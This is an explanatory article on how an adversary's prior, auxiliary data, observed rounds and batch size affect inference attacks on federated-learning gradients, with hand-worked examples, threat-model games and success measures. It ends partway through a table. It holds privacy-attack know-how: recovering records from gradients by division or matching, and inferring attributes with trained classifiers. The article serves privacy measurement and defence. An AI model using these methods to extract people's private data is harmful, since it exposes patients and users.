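# How an adversary's knowledge changes the strength of inference attacks on gradients: priors, auxiliary data, observed rounds and batch size

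## What shared gradients are and what can be inferred from them

An inference attack on gradients is an attempt to learn facts about private data from the numbers that several parties exchange while training a machine-learning model together. Hospitals, banks and phone makers train models this way when they cannot or would rather not pool their records. Each party keeps its records and sends out a gradient, which is a list with one number for each adjustable part of the model, describing how that part should change for the model to fit the records better. Because the gradient depends on the records, it leaks some information about them. How much an adversary can infer depends partly on what it knew about the data beforehand, how many similar records it holds, how many gradients it sees, and how many records each gradient averages over.

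### A gradient worked by hand

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Take one that predicts the length of a hospital stay in days from a patient's age in decades (x₁) and sex (x₂, with 1 for a woman and 0 for a man):

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The parameters are the two weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b, with current values 1, 2 and 0. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Here it is half the squared error, ½(prediction − y)², where y is the true length of stay. The gradient contains the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its slope. If e is the error, prediction − y, the gradient for one record is (e·x₁, e·x₂, e).

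| Record | Age in decades | Sex | True stay | Prediction | Error e | Gradient for (w₁, w₂, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | −2 | (−6, −2, −2) |
| B | 5 | 1 | 11 | 7 | −4 | (−20, −4, −4) |
| Average of A and B | | | | | | (−13, −3, −3) |

The two records form a batch of size k = 2. Training normally uses the average in the last row. With a step size of 0.01, the parameters become 1.13, 2.03 and 0.03, and the average loss on the two patients falls from 5 to about 3.3.

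Someone who has never seen the patient can recover all of record A from the model and the record's gradient, (−6, −2, −2), without guessing. The last number in the gradient is the error, and dividing the other two by it gives 3 and 1, which represent a woman of thirty. This step doesn't require the model. Someone who also has the model can compute the prediction, 5, and subtract the error, −2, to get the seven-day stay.

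The same division works inside neural networks, because each unit in a fully connected layer applies this formula with its own weights and bias. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that one can compute the input to such a layer from the gradients wherever the layer sits in the network, as long as at least one unit's error signal is not zero. Image classifiers usually have their fully connected layers at the end, so the division there recovers the features that earlier layers computed from the image, which reveal less than the image but are still informative.

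Averaging only partly prevents recovery by division. Dividing the averaged gradients gives −13/−3, or about 4.33, for age, and −3/−3 = 1 for sex. The age result corresponds to about 43 years, which matches neither patient. It is an average of the true values, 3 and 5, weighted by the errors, and it can fall outside that range when the errors have opposite signs. If record B's error had been +1, the division would have returned an age of ten. The sex is exactly right because both patients are women, and it would also be right for a batch of two hundred women, unless the errors happened to sum to zero.

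### Rounds, and who sees the gradients

In federated learning, which dates from 2016, participants called clients train a model together by sending gradients or model updates to a coordinating server while keeping their data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists among its uses next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and models that hospitals train on medical records and banks train on payment data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes the usual round of training, in which the server picks some clients, they download the current model, each computes an update on its own data, and the server combines the updates to change the model. A Japanese keyboard model in Google's older system took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round.

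What a client sends depends on the protocol, and Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two in *SoK*, a survey of gradient leakage. In federated SGD, the client puts all its records into one batch and sends the exact gradient. In federated averaging, it trains locally for many steps and sends back the changed model, so the server learns only the total change. A client with 320 records, batches of 32 and five passes over its data takes 50 steps, and the server has to infer the records from the combined change. Du and colleagues prove that reconstructing the records gets harder as the number of local steps grows.

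Most of the literature assumes that the observer is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and studies whatever it receives. An eavesdropper could do the same with any traffic it can read. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) shows that another participant can also learn a good deal by comparing successive versions of the shared model and subtracting its own contribution. Suppose two hospitals each hold one of the patient records above. The hospital with record B sees the parameters move by 0.13, 0.03 and 0.03 and works out that the average gradient was (−13, −3, −3). It doubles this and subtracts its own gradient, (−20, −4, −4), to get record A's gradient, (−6, −2, −2). With more participants, the remainder is the sum of all the others' gradients, and the adversary may learn that somebody's data has a property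 without learning whose.

System designers can limit what the server sees. Google's older keyboard system used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of many uploads but hides each one. In the newer system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data to sealed hardware where training happens, and the operator can view only the results that a published program releases. The assumption that the server sees each client's gradient is therefore false in some large deployments.

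A malicious server goes further and tampers with the model it sends out. If it chooses the weights so that a given unit responds to only one record in the batch, the division above works again. Du and colleagues think that clients would notice such tampering. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARES* that clients, who depend on the server for the model, have little insight into what it does. Their attack changes only the parameter values, not the architecture. Work on inference from gradients more commonly assumes a passive observer.

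### What the adversary may be after

In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) treat attribute, property, distribution and user inference as attempts to guess a sensitive variable, and they define one formal game that covers all four. Membership inference and reconstruction target individual records.

| Attack | What the adversary wants to find out | Example |
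|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | The value of a field inside the records | The sex column of census records |
| Property inference | A fact that the records leave out but that correlates with their contents | Patients' sex, after the hospital has deleted that column |
| Distribution inference | The proportion of records with some property | Whether women make up none of the batch, up to a fifth, up to two fifths, and so on |
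| User inference | Whose data produced the gradient | Which of five candidate speakers made the recordings |
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Whether a known list of visited places was used |
| Reconstruction (gradient inversion) | The records themselves | A photograph, pixel by pixel |

Terminology varies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "property inference" for attacks on proportions, which Li and colleagues call distributional. NIST also defines attribute inference as an attack by someone who already knows some of the record's other details, while the adversary in Li and colleagues' experiments knows only the record's gradient. This difference affects results because someone who knows a patient's other details can often guess the missing one without the gradient.

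Outside toy models, an adversary usually infers its answer with a trained classifier rather than by division. It takes records for which it already knows the answer, computes their gradients on the current model, and trains the classifier to tell the gradients apart. Melis and colleagues used this attack on a model trained to recognise gender from face photographs. Their classifier reached an AUROC of 1.0 at identifying batches in which everyone wore sunglasses, although sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender in that data. (AUROC is the probability that an attack scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) They suggest that the network's lower layers had learned to separate faces by many kinds of features, whether or not the task needed them.

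Membership inference can be simple when the data is text or a list of places. Models for such data keep one row of parameters for each word or place, and only the rows for items in the batch receive a non-zero gradient. The adversary can therefore see which items the batch contains and check whether they include everything in the target record. When Melis and colleagues tried this on location data with batches of 100, the attack flagged every member, and 99% of the records it flagged were members.

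Reconstruction usually works by matching. The adversary starts from random noise, computes the gradient which that noise would produce, and adjusts the noise until its gradient resembles the one it observed:

x̂ = the x that minimises ‖∇L(x) − g‖²

Here g is the observed gradient and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the candidate. Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the two gradients instead of the distance between them, and recovered recognisable photographs from the gradients of large trained networks.

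### Secrets of a batch and secrets of a record

In the worked example, the patients' sex could still be inferred after averaging because every record in the batch shared it, but their ages could not because each age belonged to one record. Adding records tends to hide what is particular to one of them and make a fact they all share easier to see. Most disagreements about whether averaging protects people depend on which of these kinds of information is at stake.

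Domingo-Ferrer (2025) questions in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* whether properties of a whole data set are private, since they reveal hardly anything about any one person in it. One of his examples is whether a classifier's training data included Google traffic. His argument seems right for a model trained on millions of people's records. He allows an exception for federated learning, because the client may be a phone that holds its owner's health measurements, and a property of that data set is also a property of the owner.

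Li and colleagues study this exceptional case. They assume that data differ between participants but are alike within each one, and for that reason they leave out membership inference and reconstruction. They also draw every record in a batch (16 by default) from people with the same attribute value, so even attribute inference targets a shared secret. Their success rates therefore do not apply to inferring one person's attribute from a mixed batch. In an intermediate case, Melis and colleagues identified who wrote online reviews with an AUROC above 0.95 when only three in ten reviews in the batch were by that person.

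### What the adversary knows or sees

Four factors describe the adversary's position in what follows. The prior is the set of probabilities the adversary gives to the possible answers before it sees any gradient. Shadow data, also called auxiliary data, are records that resemble the private ones and that the adversary uses to train its attack. The number of observed rounds is how many times the adversary sees a gradient from the same source. The batch size is the number of records behind each of those gradients, which the adversary usually does not choose.

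### Differential privacy in brief

The standard defence with a mathematical guarantee is differential privacy. During training, the system first clips the gradients, shrinking any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed length. In the example, record A's gradient has length 6.6 and record B's 20.8, so clipping at 5 shortens both, B's much more. The system then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping length, enough to blur the difference any one record could make. The parameter epsilon (ε) limits the effect that one record can still have. Adding or removing a record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and 2.7 for ε = 1. A common variant adds a small allowance, delta, to this bound. Large values of ε are common in practice. NIST gives the example of the 2020 US census release, where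 ε = 19.61 and the factor is over 300 million.

A differential privacy guarantee covers whatever unit the system clips and adds noise for. If the unit is a record, the guarantee limits membership inference but, as Melis and colleagues point out, does not prevent an adversary from inferring a property that a group of records shares. Protecting a participant's entire contribution would also protect against this, but when they tried it, the joint model failed to converge with the small number of participants in their experiments.

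## Writing the threat model as a game

To measure how much an adversary's knowledge matters, a researcher must state the threat model precisely enough to test it in an experiment, usually as a game between two players. A challenger holds the data, picks a secret and trains the model. An adversary receives whatever the threat model allows it to see and guesses the secret. Each run ends in a win or a loss, and thousands of runs give a success rate. Cryptographers have long defined security with such games, and *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) traces their use in machine-learning privacy to a formal definition of attribute inference from 2016.

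### The ten steps

Li and colleagues define one game for all four of their attacks. Take the hospital that has deleted the sex column from its records, so that the secret, a, is the patients' sex. Each record has fields x and a label y, the outcome that the model learns to predict. The game runs like this:

1. The challenger sets the model's starting parameters.
2. It draws a training set of n records from the population.
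3. It draws the secret a from the prior, P(a).
4. It draws a batch of k records that fit the secret, here k women or k men.
5. It computes the gradient of the current model on that batch.
6. It applies a defence M to the gradient, such as adding noise, and releases the result. Without a defence it releases the gradient as it is.
7. It trains the model on the whole training set for one epoch, meaning one pass over the data.
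8. It repeats steps 5 to 7 until r rounds have passed.
9. The adversary receives the loss function, the training algorithm and the joint distribution P(x, y, a), which describes how records and secrets go together. For every round in a set R, it also receives the model's parameters and the released gradient. An adaptive adversary receives the defence M as well, and a static one does not.
10. The adversary names a value for the secret and wins if the value is right.

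The challenger draws the secret and the batch once, before the loop begins. An adversary that observes ten rounds therefore sees ten gradients of the same records, computed on ten versions of the model. A real client might take a fresh batch each round, which would show the adversary new records with the same secret. Results from this game may not hold in that setting.

Step 7 is also a simplification. The model learns from the whole training set in one place, and no other client's update interferes. Li and colleagues made this choice to concentrate on the gradients. It also avoids a difficulty that Salem and colleagues describe, which is that a game's sequence of steps does not represent federated learning well because many parties act at the same time. The simplification leaves out secure aggregation and client sampling, so the game describes one client whose every gradient in R reaches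 the adversary unmixed.

### Where the adversary's knowledge enters

Most of what the adversary knows arrives in step 9, but each item corresponds to a choice that the challenger made earlier.

| What varies | Where it sits in the game | Weaker and stronger versions |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The challenger uses P(a) in step 3 and reveals it in step 9 | The adversary treats all answers as equally likely, or knows how common each one is |
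| Shadow data | The challenger draws the batch from the joint distribution in step 4 and reveals that distribution in step 9 | The adversary holds a few sample records, or many |
| Observed rounds | The set R in step 9 | One round, or all r of them |
| Batch size | The number k in step 4 | The client chooses it, and a larger k can help or hinder the adversary |
| Knowledge of the defence | M acts in step 6, and only an adaptive adversary receives it in step 9 | Static, or adaptive |

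In the game, the adversary receives the exact distribution of records and secrets. Nobody has this in practice, since it would require knowing how every possible patient record relates to the patient's sex. The experiments use a finite set of shadow data instead, so their adversary is weaker than the one in the game. When the experimental attack scores poorly, the cause may be a small sample or a badly chosen classifier, and the game's definition is not enough to tell which.

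The game can also include an adversary that already knows some of the record's other fields. Li and colleagues suggest training the classifier on the gradient together with the known fields, using shadow records that match those fields.

### One game, four attacks

The type of attack depends only on what a stands for and how the challenger picks records after drawing a. The joint distribution is P(x, y, a) = P(a) · P(x, y | a), where P(x, y | a) is the distribution of records with secret a. Li and colleagues produce this distribution by filtering an existing data set and never write it down.

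For attribute inference, a is a column of the records. The challenger picks a value for it, either with equal probability or in proportion to how common each value is in the training set, and fills the batch with records that have that value. Property inference works the same way, except that the model's input omits the column. On the two tabular data sets, the attacks did about equally well with and without the column.

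For distribution inference, a is one of six ranges for the proportion of records that have the property. The first range contains only zero, and the other five each span a fifth. The challenger picks a range, then a proportion α inside it, and builds a batch in which αk records, rounded down, have the property.

In user inference, the secret a is a person's identity. Unlike the other secrets, identity has no fixed set of possible answers, and the people in the game are usually not in the adversary's shadow data. The challenger therefore names five candidates at random at the start of each run. The adversary has a sample batch from each candidate, computes the gradient of each batch, and picks the candidate whose gradient is most similar to the observed one. It measures similarity with a neural network it has trained on other people's gradients.

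### The test bed

Li and colleagues ran the game on five public data sets.

| Data set | Contents | The model predicts | Secret | Correlation of secret with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 records from the 1994 US census | Income above $50,000 | Sex | −0.20 |
| Health | Medical records of over 55,000 patients | Whether an index of mortality risk is above zero | Sex (male, female or unknown) | −0.11 |
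| CREMA-D | 7,442 emotional speech recordings by 91 actors | Which of four emotions | Speaker's sex | −0.01 |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of faces | Whether the person is smiling | High cheekbones | 0.69 |
| UTKFace | 22,012 photographs of faces | Which of three age groups | Which of four ethnic groups | −0.18 |

The last column matters for interpreting the results because we would expect to find a secret in the gradient if it were closely tied to what the model learns. That tie is strong only in CelebA, where cheekbones look higher on a smiling face.

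The models are small. Adult and Health use a network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, CREMA-D uses two layers of 64 units on 988 audio features, and the photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, go through nine convolutional layers. A gradient has 67,716 numbers for CREMA-D and 45,922 for CelebA. When Li and colleagues widened the networks, attacks tended to improve slightly, but mostly within the margin of error. This is some evidence that the results aren't peculiar to tiny models, but it is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

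Each data set splits into a private training part, a test part for evaluating the model, and a public part that supplies the shadow data. For attribute, property and distribution inference, the private part has 5,000 records and the adversary holds 1,000 shadow records by default, divided equally among the possible answers. On Adult, that means 500 women and 500 men. Because all parts come from the same data set, the shadow data resemble the private data as closely as possible, which favours the adversary. For user inference, the split is by person, with 15 private and 30 public speakers on CREMA-D, and 150 private and 300 public people on CelebA.

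The adversary's classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 50 decision trees. It did best of the five types of classifier that Li and colleagues tried on Adult with single-record batches. Because gradients are long, the adversary first shortens them by keeping only the largest of every three consecutive values (tabular data) or every ten (speech and images).

The default batch size is 16 for attribute and property inference, 128 for distribution inference and 8 for user inference. The larger batch for distribution inference makes sense because proportions are rounded down to whole records. One record is 6.25% of a batch of 16, so any smaller proportion gives a batch with no records with the property. If the challenger draws proportions evenly between zero and a fifth, this happens in 31% of runs, and no adversary could tell those batches from ones in the "none" range. With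 128 records it happens in about 4%. The batch for user inference is small because Li and colleagues keep only people with at least twice as many records as the batch size, and most people in CelebA have 16 photographs or fewer.

Li and colleagues use 5,000 runs per experiment for attribute, property and distribution inference and 1,000 for user inference. They repeat everything with five random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. If the runs were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 runs and 1.6 points with 1,000. They aren't fully independent, because 5,000 batches of 16 drawn from 5,000 private records use each record about 16 times, so the spread between seeds is probably a better guide to the uncertainty.

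### Why small differences between games matter

Salem and colleagues surveyed published games and found that many games presented as formalising the same attack differ in details that can change the results substantially. In one of their examples, membership inference, the challenger flips a coin to decide whether to show the adversary a training record or another record. The games differ in whether that other record is drawn from the whole population or only from records outside the training set.

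Suppose half of the population's records are identical, say blank forms, and the others are all different. A training set of ten records almost certainly includes a blank form (the chance that it doesn't is 1 in 1,024). If the challenger excludes training records on tails, a blank form almost always means heads. An adversary that answers "member" for blank forms and "non-member" for everything else then wins about 75% of the time without looking at the model. If the challenger draws from the whole population on tails, the same adversary wins half the time. Two researchers could therefore report success rates of 75% and 50% for the same adversary and the same model.

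*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses the version with the exclusion. The exclusion probably makes no difference there, because the data are photographs, and two independently drawn photographs are hardly ever identical. Salem and colleagues also count this choice among the less important ones in general. It could matter more for census rows with a handful of coarse fields, where duplicates are common.

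In almost every setting, what the result describes depends on who picks the target record. If the challenger draws it at random, as in Li and colleagues' main game, the result describes the average case. If the game specifies one record, the result describes the risk to that record. If the adversary picks the record, it can choose an outlier that leaves an unusually clear trace, and the result approximates the worst case. Outliers can be at high risk even when the average risk is low, so Li and colleagues add a separate audit game in which the adversary chooses the record.

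Salem and colleagues prove that, in the standard versions of the membership inference and reconstruction games, a model can resist membership inference and still be vulnerable to reconstruction. This is surprising because rebuilding a record seems harder than recognising it, but the adversaries in the two games have unequal knowledge. The reconstruction adversary knows every training record except one, while the membership adversary knows only the general distribution. Once the membership adversary was given the same knowledge, any successful reconstruction attack could serve as a membership attack, so resistance to membership inference implied resistance to reconstruction.

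The design of a game also determines what success rate counts as guessing. *DeSIA* (2025) studies attribute inference from published statistics, and in its game the defender first replaces everyone's sensitive value with a uniformly random one. An adversary who knows a person's other details then learns nothing about the sensitive value from them, so any success beyond a random guess must come from the statistics. This isolates the leak, but it would not work for property inference from gradients, where the leak depends on the correlation between the secret and the remaining fields. Randomizing the secret would remove that correlation.

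Even two runs of the same game can be hard to compare if they draw targets from different groups, so *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) makes the group an explicit parameter of the game. If an auditor runs a separate game within each group, each game has its own reference distribution, so the two advantages are not directly comparable. The paper proposes scoring both groups against a single reference distribution that excludes both.

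Salem and colleagues recommend building a game that matches the application and stating each component, rather than having everyone adopt one standard game. A comparison of a weak adversary with a strong one should therefore use two games that differ only in the line that grants the extra knowledge.

### Four ways to score the adversary

The success rate p is the share of runs that the adversary wins. It is easy to understand but not very informative without a baseline. For example, if an attribute has only one possible value, every adversary scores 100%.

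The advantage corrects for this. It compares p with p*, the success rate of the baseline guess, which is the best one available without the gradient:

advantage = (p − p*) / (1 − p*), or zero if p is below p*

An advantage of 0 means the gradient did not help, and 1 means the adversary always wins. With two equally likely answers, p* is ½ and the formula becomes 2p − 1, so a 75% success rate gives an advantage of 0.5. In Li and colleagues' experiments on attribute and property inference, the adversary knows how common each answer is, and p* is the share of the most common answer. For distribution and user inference, the adversary treats the answers as equally likely, so p* is 1/6 and 1/5 respectively.

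AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It uses the classifier's scores rather than the adversary's final guesses, so it doesn't depend on how common each answer is or where the adversary sets its threshold. When there are more than two answers, Li and colleagues compute AUROC for each answer against all the others and average the results.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. TPR at 1% FPR is the TPR when the threshold is set so that the attack wrongly flags only 1% of the other cases. It measures how many real cases the adversary can identify with confidence.

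Carlini and colleagues explain why averages can't replace this measure by comparing two hypothetical membership attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average success rate, but A is a serious breach for some people and B is useless. They also found that a simple real attack, which flags a record when the model's error on it is low, reached 60% accuracy on an image classifier but was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of records about which it was most confident. It was good at recognising records that were not in the training set, which is rarely what an adversary wants.

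According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), recent work on the strongest membership attacks concentrates on an FPR of 1% or less. Carlini and colleagues go as low as 0.001%. The number of runs limits how low an FPR can be measured reliably. If Li and colleagues' 5,000 runs divide evenly between two answers, each answer has 2,500 runs, and an FPR of 1% is 25 false alarms. At 0.1% there would be two or three, so the result would depend on a couple of unusual batches.

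### A simple model that connects the measures

Papers often report only one or two of these measures, but a standard model from signal detection can approximately convert between them. The model assumes that the adversary's scores are normally distributed for each of two answers, with the same standard deviation but different means. The separation d is the distance between the means, in standard deviations.

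If X₀ is the score of a random case with the first answer and X₁ that of one with the second, AUROC is the probability that X₁ − X₀ is above zero. That difference is itself normal, with average d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. Hence

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives the proof in a more general form that allows different spreads.

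For the best success rate with two equally likely answers, the adversary puts its threshold halfway between the averages, at a distance of d/2 from each. It is right whenever a score falls on the correct side, which has probability

best p = Φ(d/2)

as *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) derives. For TPR at 1% FPR, the threshold has to lie 2.33 standard deviations above the lower average, so that only 1% of the other cases exceed it. The share of real cases above it is Φ(d − 2.33).

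| Separation d | AUROC | Best success rate | Advantage | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% | 0.38 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 0.68 | 37% |

An adversary with an AUROC of 0.76 is wrong almost one time in three and can confidently identify fewer than one case in ten. From d = 1 to d = 2, AUROC rises by only 0.16, while the share of confident identifications quadruples.

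The model can also be used in reverse, to calculate d from a reported AUROC and then the other measures from d. This allows a check against Li and colleagues' results. Their attribute attack on Adult, using all observed rounds, had an AUROC of 0.9991, from which the model predicts a TPR of 98% at 1% FPR, matching the measured value. For user inference on CelebA, with an AUROC of 0.8935, the model predicts 29%, and they measured 28%. For attribute inference on Health, it predicts 14%, and they measured 16%. The agreement is closer than one might expect, given that the last two attacks have more than two possible answers and all the figures are averages over seeds.

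The model works less well for attacks on individual records. The low-error attack that Carlini and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 60%, which corresponds to a d of about 0.5. The model therefore predicts that the attack finds 0.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, but it found none. The attack's scores separate members from non-members at only one end of the scale, while the model assumes two curves of the same shape. Attack A breaks this assumption in the opposite direction, because it identifies a few users perfectly and the rest not at all.

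The d calculated from AUROC can also understate what an adversary can infer when the two answers' scores have different spreads. If both answers produce the same average score but one produces more extreme scores in both directions, the AUROC is 0.5 and the implied d is zero, yet an adversary could still beat a coin flip by checking whether a score is extreme. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* finds that when the averages are widely separated and the spreads are very unequal, this d can be almost 30% too low.

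## Prior knowledge and the guess made without the gradient

An adversary who knows that two thirds of a hospital's patients are men can guess "man" for every patient and be right two times in three without looking at a gradient. That accuracy is the baseline an attack has to beat. The attack itself also depends on this prior knowledge, because the adversary has to weigh it against the evidence from the gradient.

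### Bayes' rule for one gradient

Take the game from the previous section with two possible secrets, a batch of women or a batch of men, and one observed gradient g. Bayes' rule gives the adversary's belief after seeing g:

P(women | g) / P(men | g) = [P(women) / P(men)] × [P(g | women) / P(g | men)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds and the first bracket is the prior odds. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier this gradient is if the batch holds women than if it holds men. The rule comes from the fact that P(a | g)·P(g) and P(g | a)·P(a) both equal the probability that answer a and gradient g occur together. Setting them equal and dividing the equation for women by the one for men cancels P(g). The gradient affects only the likelihood ratio, which the adversary estimates from shadow data.

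Without the gradient, the adversary's best guess is the answer with the highest prior. The gradient changes that guess only if the likelihood ratio in favor of another answer exceeds the prior odds against it. If 68% of batches hold men, the odds against women are 2.1 to 1, so the adversary should switch to "women" only when the gradient is more than 2.1 times as likely under that answer as under "men". Weaker evidence for "women" makes the adversary less sure of "men" but doesn't change its guess or its success rate.

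### Why the attack trains on balanced classes

A classifier trained on gradients learns the proportions of answers in its training set as well as the evidence in the gradients. If 68% of its training batches contain men, its output leans towards men. Li and colleagues found it better to train on equal numbers of each answer and add the prior as a separate term. They describe the balanced classifier as modelling P(a | g) / P(a), where a is the answer and g is the gradient. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(g | a) / P(g). Since P(g) is the same for every answer, the ratio ranks the answers on the evidence from the gradient alone.

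Suppose the balanced classifier assigns "women" a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If women make up 32% of the population, the prior odds are 0.47, so the posterior odds are 3 × 0.47 = 1.41 and the adversary should estimate the probability at 59%.

Li and colleagues report that this method is more stable when there are few shadow records and one answer is rare. With 100 shadow records and an answer that 10% of people have, a proportional sample contains ten examples of that answer and a balanced one contains 50. The adversary can also change the prior without retraining the classifier, and can count the prior only once when combining several rounds. The method assumes that the classifier's scores behave like probabilities, which may not be true of a small random forest. If none of its 50 trees votes for an answer, that answer's score is zero and remains zero when multiplied by the prior.

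### How much the gradient added

Li and colleagues' property inference attack on the Adult census data shows why a success rate needs its baseline. The adversary inferred sex after the system had added differential privacy noise to the gradients (ε = 6.46 per step). It succeeded 69.95% of the time, with an advantage of 0.0598. Rearranging the formula for advantage gives the baseline:

p* = (p − advantage) / (1 − advantage) = (0.6995 − 0.0598) / (1 − 0.0598) ≈ 0.68

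The same attack against weaker noise had a success rate of 0.9437 and an advantage of 0.8239, which again imply that always guessing the larger group would have been right 68% of the time. Against the stronger noise, the gradient therefore added about two points. A different version of the attack was right 57% of the time, which is better than a coin flip but eleven points worse than always guessing the larger group.

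It would be wrong to conclude from the two points that the noisy gradient contained almost nothing. The attack's AUROC was 0.70, which corresponds to a separation d of about 0.75 in the model with two normal curves. If the two answers were equally common, an adversary with that separation would be right 65% of the time and have an advantage of 0.29. With a prior of 68 to 32, the best threshold moves from d/2 to d/2 + ln(0.68/0.32)/d ≈ 1.38, and the success rate is

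0.68 × Φ(1.38) + 0.32 × Φ(0.75 − 1.38) ≈ 0.71

This is close to the measured 0.70, and the advantage falls to about 0.08. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the advantage is more than three times as large when the answers are balanced. Advantage corrects for the baseline but still depends on it, so we shouldn't compare advantages for a common attribute and a rare one as if they measured the same leak.

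### A wrong prior

Suppose 10% of people have some condition, and the adversary sees a gradient that is three times as likely if the person has it as if they don't. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 3 to 9 and the probability is 0.25. An adversary who wrongly assumes that half of all people have the condition gets 0.75 instead. It will guess that the person has the condition every time it sees such a gradient, and will be wrong three times out of four.

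To see the effect on the success rate, suppose the gradient either shows a signal or does not. The signal appears for 60% of people with the condition and 20% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 3. It is absent for 40% and 80% of these groups respectively, a likelihood ratio of one half.

| True share with the condition | Best guess without the gradient | Adversary knows the true share | Adversary assumes 50% | Adversary assumes 10% |
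|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| 30% | 70% | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

In the top row, the adversary who assumes 50% does twelve points worse than one who never looks at the gradient. The adversary with the right prior never guesses that anyone has the condition, so its success rate is no better than without the gradient, although its probability estimate for some people rises from 10% to 25%. In the middle row, assuming 50% is harmless because it leads to the same guesses as the right prior. The AUROC is 0.70 in every cell because the prior does not change how the attack ranks people.

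Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, measured how a wrong prior affected an adversary's accuracy on the Adult data. The adversary used imputation, which means predicting a missing field from the known ones, and learned the pattern from an auxiliary sample. In the private data, 52% of people had the sensitive value. As the researchers lowered that share in the auxiliary sample from 50% to 10%, accuracy fell. At 20% and below, imputation was less accurate than two attacks that queried the trained model without any auxiliary data, which reached roughly 70%. This was true for every sample size from 100 to 5,000, so more data did not correct the wrong prior. An adversary who trained on balanced classes and learned the true share from elsewhere should have been able to correct it, provided the sample was unrepresentative only in that share.

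### Which measures move with the prior

Success rate and advantage depend on the prior, and so does precision, the share of the attack's positive calls that are correct. If π is the share of people who have the sensitive value,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule again, with "the attack flagged this person" as the evidence and TPR/FPR as the likelihood ratio. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, developed a precision-based measure for cases where only a small fraction of the candidates are members. An attack with a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1% looks very different as the share falls:

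| Share with the sensitive value | Correct flags per 10,000 people | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* counts an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member. The TPR must then be at least 171 times the FPR, so an attack that finds half the members may wrongly flag at most 0.3% of non-members. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the limit is 0.03%.

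TPR at a fixed FPR, like AUROC, doesn't change with the prior, because each rate is computed within one group. The prior can affect AUROC when a secret has more than two values, because AUROC then compares each value with all the others combined, and the mix of those others depends on how common each value is. A change in the population can also change the scores themselves, for example if the condition is rarer among younger patients and their gradients look different.

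To attack at a fixed FPR, the adversary has to choose its threshold without knowing the private answers, so its actual FPR may differ from its target. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues with thresholds set on the adversary's own shadow models. The actual FPRs missed their targets, and with membership priors of 10% or less, precision often fell from near-perfect to much lower levels. Exceeding the target FPR lowers precision more when the value is rare. If an attack with a TPR of 5% aims for an FPR of 0.1% and gets 0.3%, its precision falls from 98% to 94% at a prior of 50%, but from 85% to 65% at 10%.

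### When the adversary knows part of the record

An adversary often knows some of a target's details. If φ stands for the known fields, the prior P(a) in Bayes' rule becomes P(a | φ), and the baseline guess becomes the best prediction of the missing field from φ. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) gives the example of an attack that infers a person's sex with 98% accuracy. If the targets are construction workers and 98% of construction workers are men, always answering "man" reaches that accuracy and reveals nothing new about the targets, though 98% looks alarming next to a 50% baseline.

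Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether published attacks had this flaw. They trained neural networks to predict the surgical procedure in Texas hospital records and income in 2019 US census data, using 50,000 records from each data set. The adversary knew every field except the sensitive one. The usual attack tries each possible value in the missing field and picks the one that makes the model most confident of the true label. The researchers compared its accuracy with that of imputation, which does not use the model.

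| Method | Census, sex | Census, race | Hospital, sex | Hospital, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
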